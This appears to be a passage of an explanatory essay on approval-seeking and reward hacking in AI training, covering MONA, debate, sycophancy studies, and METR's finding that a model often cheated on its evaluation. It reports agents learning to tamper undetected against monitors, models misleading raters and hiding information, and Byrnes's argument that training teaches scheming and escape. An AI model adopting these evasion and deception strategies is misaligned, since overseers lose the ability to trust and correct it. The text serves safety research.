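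The programming result depends partly on how the judging model scores tests. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a myopic system could write them and still get full marks. Lindner replied that the model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't try a judge that scored correctness alone. Lindner expects raters to make similar distinctions in real use, because the first step of a hidden plan usually looks odd and a rater will score it slightly below a sensible step. This requires less of the rater than detecting the plan, but it fails if the odd step looks just as good to her.

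Persuasion still works within one step. The model sometimes wrote code that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer, and the defence against this was a penalty for long programs, not MONA. Filan also raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a rater judging the first paragraph of a book imagines the rest of it. If she imagines a bestseller and overlooks that it will be propaganda, her approval rewards the start of a long plan that she would reject if she understood it.

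### What the overseer may look at

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what the action actually leads to. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen copy by hinting at nationality, and multi-step hacking returned.

They rank other sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who approves an action only if she could complete the plan herself, but this rules out most of what a more capable system could add. They expect the best choice will often be an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be while the system continues the task. Better predictors can bring the problem back. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a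 high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick without knowing about it. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores each action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA limits performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, because they consider monitoring sufficient for those, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. Designers also have to make each step small enough to judge accurately, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

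### Goals that the system can choose by asking

Some systems keep learning what to pursue while they pursue it. They can then earn more by steering what they learn towards an easier goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that limit this. A learning process is unriggable if the system's actions can't change the expected result of its learning, meaning the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world, which the system can only discover, determine the reward function:

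$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is everything the system has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible world. The system's history affects its estimate of $R$ only by showing which world it is in.

In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The child gets a reward of 10 for adopting banking and 1 for adopting medicine.

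| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with each career equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with each career equally likely | Can change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

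In the last case, the child asks the mother even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 point whatever the career, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is still more than 1. Asking her is worse under both reward functions, yet the child gains by it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads a system to make this kind of certain sacrifice.

Unriggable processes can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

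In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could ask a parent which career to pursue, collect money or collect a stethoscope. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent never asked. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so going straight for the money scored 4.9 under its own estimate of the reward but −0.1 under the correct reward. An approval-based system might similarly avoid showing the rater a case that she would reject.

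One remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the system's interference. Suppose a system is told to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. It can write a high number itself. If the instruction instead refers to what that person would have written had nobody switched the system on, tampering with the envelope doesn't change the reward. In the grid world, an agent with a fixed counterfactual rule (the right career is the one the mother would name if asked) went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

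Uninfluenceability requires designers to settle much more in advance. A process that people can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable, so uninfluenceability conflicts with correcting mistakes later. The definition also covers only how the system learns its reward, so a bad reward can satisfy it. If the designers fix "the button goes down" as the reward from the start, the system has nothing to learn about its reward and therefore no learning to influence. This process fully meets the definition, but the system still gets the full reward for a convincing fake.

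### Approval with hindsight

A rater who judges a proposal has to predict its effects, and a persuasive system can exploit her mistakes. Waiting until she knows the effects removes some of this difficulty. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a method in which overseers see the real or simulated outcome of the system's action before they rate the action.

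The concealment example gives a rough idea of how reliable hindsight has to be. The rater scores an apparent strawberry at 0.925, a fake that she recognises at −0.5 and an empty pedestal at 0. If the consequences expose a fake with probability $h$, and her beliefs otherwise stay the same, a fake earns on average

$$(1-h)\times 0.925 + h \times (-0.5) = 0.925 - 1.425h$$

This falls below 0 only when $h$ exceeds about 65%. Biting into the fruit will expose nearly every fake, but bad medical or financial advice may take years to show its effects.

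Hindsight and MONA take opposite approaches to when the rater judges. Hindsight reduces the reward for a single misleading answer, but it also rewards a system for arranging the later events that the reward depends on, as the frozen copy in the loan task did. If the outcomes come from a simulator, the system gains nothing from tricks that the simulator can't represent. Farquhar and colleagues prefer advance judgement for very capable systems, combined with other methods against single-step hacking. Hindsight looks better suited to a system that gives short answers and has little control over what the rater sees afterwards.

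### Helpers and opponents for the rater

A persuasive proposal can defeat all of these designs, so they depend heavily on how well the rater judges proposals. Leike and colleagues suggest giving the rater helper systems trained on simpler tasks, a method they call recursive reward modelling. To judge a computer chip's design, for example, she could use one system to simulate the chip's speed, another to calculate how hot it gets and a third to look for security flaws. The people who rate each helper could have helpers of their own.

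*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested one stage of this by training a language model on human ratings to criticise code written by another model. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone. Such a helper is itself trained on approval, so it can earn reward for criticism that only sounds right, and errors at one level can pass to the next.

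In a debate, the rater also hears from an opponent of the proposal. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest training two systems to argue for different answers and rewarding the one she finds more convincing. If one system claims that a plastic strawberry is real, the other earns reward by telling her to cut it open. The approach depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them.

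*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without help, while model judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging because rewards based on approval encourage persuasion. But the debaters could quote passages that a program had verified, so the judges had some evidence that the debaters couldn't fake.

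Debate's advantage seems to depend on the debaters having information that the rater lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate consistently beat a single adviser assigned at random to a right or wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and gave mixed results on other tasks. The study used existing models without training them to debate, so it doesn't show what happens when two systems are trained at length to win over the same judge. Debate also requires at least one additional capable system, and it can't expose a flaw that neither debater can explain to the rater.

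### Does outward behaviour teach a system not to get caught?

Even with helpers, the rater sees what a system does but not why. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that this will eventually be fatal. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, which covers nearly all approval-based rewards. He argues that the learner cannot tell a penalty for lying and stealing from a penalty for getting caught. Because training sometimes rewards following the rules and sometimes rewards breaking them unnoticed, the strategy that fits every case is to obey unless one can get away with disobeying. He expects a system that learns this strategy to behave well under supervision while looking for chances to escape it, such as by copying itself to the internet.

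Suppose a system gains 1 by breaking a rule when nobody notices and loses 5 when somebody does, and monitors catch 90% of violations. A system that can't tell which violations they will catch loses 4.4 on average by breaking the rule. A system that can tell breaks the rule only in the 10% of cases they would miss, and gains an average of 0.1 per opportunity. Better monitoring makes this gain smaller but doesn't remove it.

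Byrnes argues that planting fake opportunities and punishing the system for taking them doesn't solve this. A prisoner who is punished for several failed escapes learns that those attempts were bad ones, and will still leave if a riot opens the gates. The system would likewise learn to recognise traps.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training against a monitor teaches evasion. In the apple-collecting world, the tampering detector caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The loan experiment is weaker evidence, because the model probably tended not to mention nationality even before training. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still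 hid nationality in its tone. Neither experiment shows a small evasion growing into a general wish to escape control, and Byrnes's conclusion depends on that step.

Commenters on the essay questioned that step. One argued that a reward covers a limited period, so training should encourage secret power-seeking only if it increases reward within that period. On this view, the essay should claim that scheming might happen, not that it will. Byrnes replied that people can plan far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, citing his ten-year-old son's thirty-year career plan. His claim is mainly about a future kind of AI that learns and plans as the human brain does. He accepts that current language models get most of their abilities from human text and that their training on ratings already resembles MONA.

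The same commenter objected that the rater's AI assistants need only be good enough that the system can't exploit them systematically, and that each generation of trusted assistants could help supervise the next. Byrnes conceded that assistants might stop the system from becoming steadily more deceptive, but maintained that it would still learn from any remaining mistakes to avoid detection. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make systems too weak. Another commenter expects commercial pressure to lengthen the period that rewards cover, since many valuable tasks take months or years.

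*Physics of RL* finds, in a mathematical toy model, that more varied training tasks make a system more likely to end up reasoning about reward instead of relying on habits that earn reward without such reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against looking only for systems that care about reward itself, because similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

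Byrnes's alternative is a reward that also depends on what happens inside the system. He thinks human social instincts work this way. A commenter answered that a system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to fake good behaviour. Byrnes partly agreed, since his argument also applies to some rewards of this kind. He hasn't worked out in detail which ones it doesn't apply to.

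## Testing a trained system for approval-seeking

None of these methods guarantees that a system will pursue the intended property, so designers also have to test what it has learned. Good ratings aren't sufficient evidence, because a system that pursues approval will get them too. A useful test includes cases where the rater would prefer a worse answer, and it needs a way to determine the right answer without relying on the rater.

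### A toy world with a fallible rater

Yudkowsky proposes such a test at the end of his strawberry article on Arbital. Designers would build a small simulated world in which a program plays the rater. The program makes systematic mistakes, and the system can press the button directly. After training, the designers add something new, such as another pattern in the rater's mistakes or another way to reach the button. This imitates a system that becomes more capable after its designers have finished checking it. The system passes if it still pursues the simple properties of the strawberry and nothing later in the chain of causes from the strawberry to the button press.

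The designers of a simulation always know whether the strawberry is real. Suppose the simulated rater mistakes plastic fruit for real fruit whenever the lamp is dim, and a locked door keeps the system away from the button during training. If plastic fruit is easier to get than real fruit, and pressing the button is easier than getting either, systems that learned different goals will behave differently after training.

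| What the system pursues | The lamp is dim | The door to the button opens | Someone disconnects the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real strawberry | Fetches fruit | Fetches fruit | Fetches fruit |
| The rater's belief | Delivers plastic | Delivers whatever convinces the rater | Delivers whatever convinces the rater |
| The press | Delivers plastic | Presses the button | Has no reason to deliver anything |
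| A strawberry or a press | Delivers plastic | Presses the button | Fetches fruit |

The last column matters because the disjunctive property and the press lead to the same behaviour in the other two.

A failure in this test is more informative than a pass. A system may ignore the open door because its goal is to get strawberries, or because it hasn't learned what the button does. Designers can make the second explanation less likely by showing the system recordings in which pressing the button brings a reward, without rewarding the system itself for pressing. They also need many trials, because a system that presses the button in 3% of trials has about a 5% chance of never pressing it in 100 trials.

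### Experiments that come close

Several experiments described earlier include parts of this test. Lang and colleagues simulated a rater with fixed and sometimes mistaken beliefs about missing error messages, and their agents learned to hide errors. Those agents could not trigger approval directly and got no new options after training. Uesato and colleagues' agents could alter the stored feedback, but it was accurate until they did. In the CoinRun experiment, the coin moved only after the first round of training, but no rater was involved.

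In a post about their paper, Lang and colleagues describe an experiment with a language model that answers a user's question. The model gets a high reward if it gives the desired answer and secretly changes a file to make that answer look true, so reinforcement learning pushes it to do both. Because the deception is rewarded directly, the experiment shows that training can teach such behaviour, but not that ordinary ratings would. None of these experiments combines a rater who errs regularly, direct access to the label and options that appear only after training.

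The best-known early example comes from the 2017 robot-hand experiment, in which raters watching on video mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand grasping it. A flat picture gives little information about depth, so the raters' mistake was regular, as Yudkowsky's test requires. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between hand and ball. This single case shows that the failure can happen without anyone planning it, but not how common it is.

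### Language models and hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with real raters. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They chose two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long text, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice.
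- In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, of which there were 34 per problem on average.

For reading, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against two reward models. One was trained on ratings of arguments about such texts from the debate study by Khan and colleagues, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with real raters' verdicts at 0.59, while the raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

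The raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the text. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. A rating counted as approval if the rater was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

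| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

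In the first column, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same questions.

Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, so a few gullible raters didn't cause the result. Raters also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

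Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or selected was more convincing. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic after training, so raters relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but it was easier to read and the rater found the fault.

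As a control, they trained models on correctness. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less than it had under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors convincing.

They also tried a probe of the kind used to extract what a model represents. It did little better than chance on their own model, although it distinguished good outputs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write vulnerable code. A detector that works on a model deliberately trained to mislead may therefore miss one that learned to mislead from ordinary rewards.

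### What the raters and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reading model had rarely seen enough of the text to answer, because the software cut each text to fit a limit of 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o, another language model, compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that the cuts had made about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they couldn't check anything against the text either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

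They then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but gave both models the full text. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

It isn't clear which change accounts for the difference in reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but when they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They also didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

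The original team defends both choices in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it. The raters in the study had three minutes, while a text of 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

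The dispute is mostly about how far the result generalises. The study is reasonable evidence that a model learns to persuade when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, but weak evidence that this happens in a well-run training process, where the model can get more reward by being right. The programming result is less affected, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the problems restored.

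### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products, where the ratings came from users instead of paid annotators. A prominent failure of training on user feedback began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become excessively flattering, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

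In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on sycophancy*, explaining that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

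Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up/down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total, the honest answer scores $1 - 0.5w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$, so the honest answer wins as long as $w$ is below 0.5. Designers could raise $w$ to 0.4 and still see the honest answer win, but another small increase, to just above 0.5, would make the flattering answer score higher.

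*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but its offline evaluations didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. Users liked the update, which persuaded OpenAI to release it.

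The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. These are also measures of approval, so the test couldn't show that approval no longer matched quality. The testers' unease was better evidence, but it was vague, and the company had no figure to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still approval but gives users time to discover bad advice. This account of the cause is the company's own early assessment, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check it.

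### How optimisation strengthens agreement

The GPT-4o episode involved several changes at once, so it can't isolate the effect of ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse that effect mathematically. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the usual objective, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The rate of agreement then changes by

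$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

The covariance, also calculated for the starting model, is positive if agreeing responses tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. So training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement is more common among the highest-reward responses than among responses overall.

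Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Agreement rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and to 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, where the optimisation pressure is stronger. If the model were confident of the facts and agreed only 0.1% of the time to begin with, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at either setting.

Average rewards can mislead a designer. Suppose corrections always score 1, and agreeing responses score 0 except for one in a hundred, which flatters the user and scores 8. Agreeing responses then average 0.08, so agreement looks safe. Under weak pressure, at $\beta = 10$, the share of agreeing responses falls from 20% to 19%. At $\beta = 1$ it rises to 74%, because the policy shifts towards the rare responses that score 8. A test at low pressure would have shown an improvement, so designers need to repeat the test at the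 pressure they intend to use.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement on average when the average log-odds of choosing it are positive. Raters can therefore choose agreement more than half the time and still produce a reward that favours correction, because a few errors that they reject almost unanimously can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

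To see how often real rewards favour agreement, researchers had a model generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set of factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This figure doesn't measure how often models agree with false beliefs, because the researchers had instructed the model to produce equal numbers of both responses.

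The scores predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest, a method called best-of-N. Larger samples produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT are a particularly risky source of reward, since users are rating answers to their own questions.

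### Whether raters have stable preferences

These studies treat a rating as a report of what the rater prefers, even if she is mistaken about the facts. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests whether people keep track of their preferences, using choice blindness, a method from psychology. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other one. Most didn't notice, and some confidently explained why they had chosen it.

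Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. After four of the choices, researchers showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why it was better. The participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it included the claim that Lucifer is a planet.

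This result doesn't prove that people lack stable preferences, because the page no longer displayed the two responses side by side and participants had no particular reason to remember unfamiliar text. Some of their explanations fitted the response they had actually chosen, so they remembered something even though they didn't object. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of these preferences were weak. Asking people to judge the same pair again a week later would test stability more directly.

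Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models that developers might use as raters. After a model had chosen one of two responses, the experimenter calmly thanked it for choosing the other. Nine models accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But when the experimenter said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. A system that learns to argue with its rater could exploit this.

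Unstable ratings also make a common test unreliable. Developers often judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts held-out ratings, but when Wu randomly reversed 10% of the training labels, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

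Reversing half the labels left no information about preferences in the training data. Picking the best of more and more responses still steadily raised the score from the reward model trained on that data, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored the responses no higher. That second model had also learned from approval, so the comparison measures lost information about ratings, not lost quality. The study doesn't establish that labels in real datasets are wrong this often, but it does show that reward can rise without any improvement in the responses.

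### When a program does the scoring

A system can also exploit a program that scores its work. This case differs because a program has no beliefs, so the system doesn't have to persuade anyone. It is closer to the robot that presses the strawberry button than to the plastic copy.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, and R&D World reports that METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

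| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range of the tasks |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success and raise the estimate. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks.

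The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how much a score can depend on whether someone checks how the system earned it. The gap doesn't measure approval-seeking, and the model's cheating on tests scored by a program doesn't establish that it would deceive a person. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*. They treat benchmark scores and learned rewards as related problems because both are proxies that can fail under optimisation, but they warn that similar symptoms don't establish a shared cause.

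### Telling approval-seeking from ordinary error

Every system makes mistakes, and raters will miss some of them. The distinctive sign of approval-seeking is that approval rises during training while independently checked quality does not, with the widest gap where raters can't check. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $F$ the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, and $M$ the share of correct outputs that they reject. Then

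$$\text{approval} - \text{quality} = (1-q)F - qM$$

A system that only makes more mistakes has a lower $q$, while one that learns to make its mistakes convincing has a higher $F$. Deceptive inflation, in the sense of Lang and colleagues' theorem, appears here as a rise in both the first term and approval.

A higher $F$ alone doesn't show approval-seeking. Suppose a system gets 40 answers out of 100 wrong, 20 with obvious mistakes and 20 with subtle ones. Raters approve 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, so $F$ is 35%. If training corrects all the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, $F$ rises to 60%, even though the system gives fewer wrong answers and raters approve 12 of them instead of 14. This is why Wen and colleagues compared errors on the same questions, and why a designer needs $q$ as well as $F$.

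Cases that are hard to check are often also hard to get right, so the comparison should include the system as it was before training. The invented figures below show the pattern to look for.

| System | Easy to check: correct / approved | Hard to check: correct / approved | Gap where checking is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% / 70% | 50% / 60% | 10 points |
| After training, ordinary error | 80% / 80% | 55% / 65% | 10 points |
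| After training, approval-seeking | 85% / 85% | 50% / 85% | 35 points |

The approval-seeking system does better than the other on everything raters can check, so a designer who looked only at those cases, or only at approval, would choose to release it.

An even better test varies the checking time and holds the task fixed. Designers can randomly assign raters to spend either three minutes or an hour on the same answers. If the extra time removes most of the approval for wrong answers, the hurried raters were approving answers because they looked correct. Wen and colleagues used one time limit for each task, so their results don't show how quickly the effect fades as raters get more time.

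A gap of this kind shows what training has rewarded, but not what the system is pursuing. The same gap would appear whether a model had merely picked up a habit of writing confidently or was predicting what each rater would believe. Giving the system new ways to obtain approval, as in Yudkowsky's test, helps to distinguish these cases, because only the model that predicts raters' beliefs has a reason to use them. Designers also have to keep the independent check out of training. If they reward a system for passing the check, or keep choosing whichever version passes, they are optimizing the system to satisfy the check as well as the raters.
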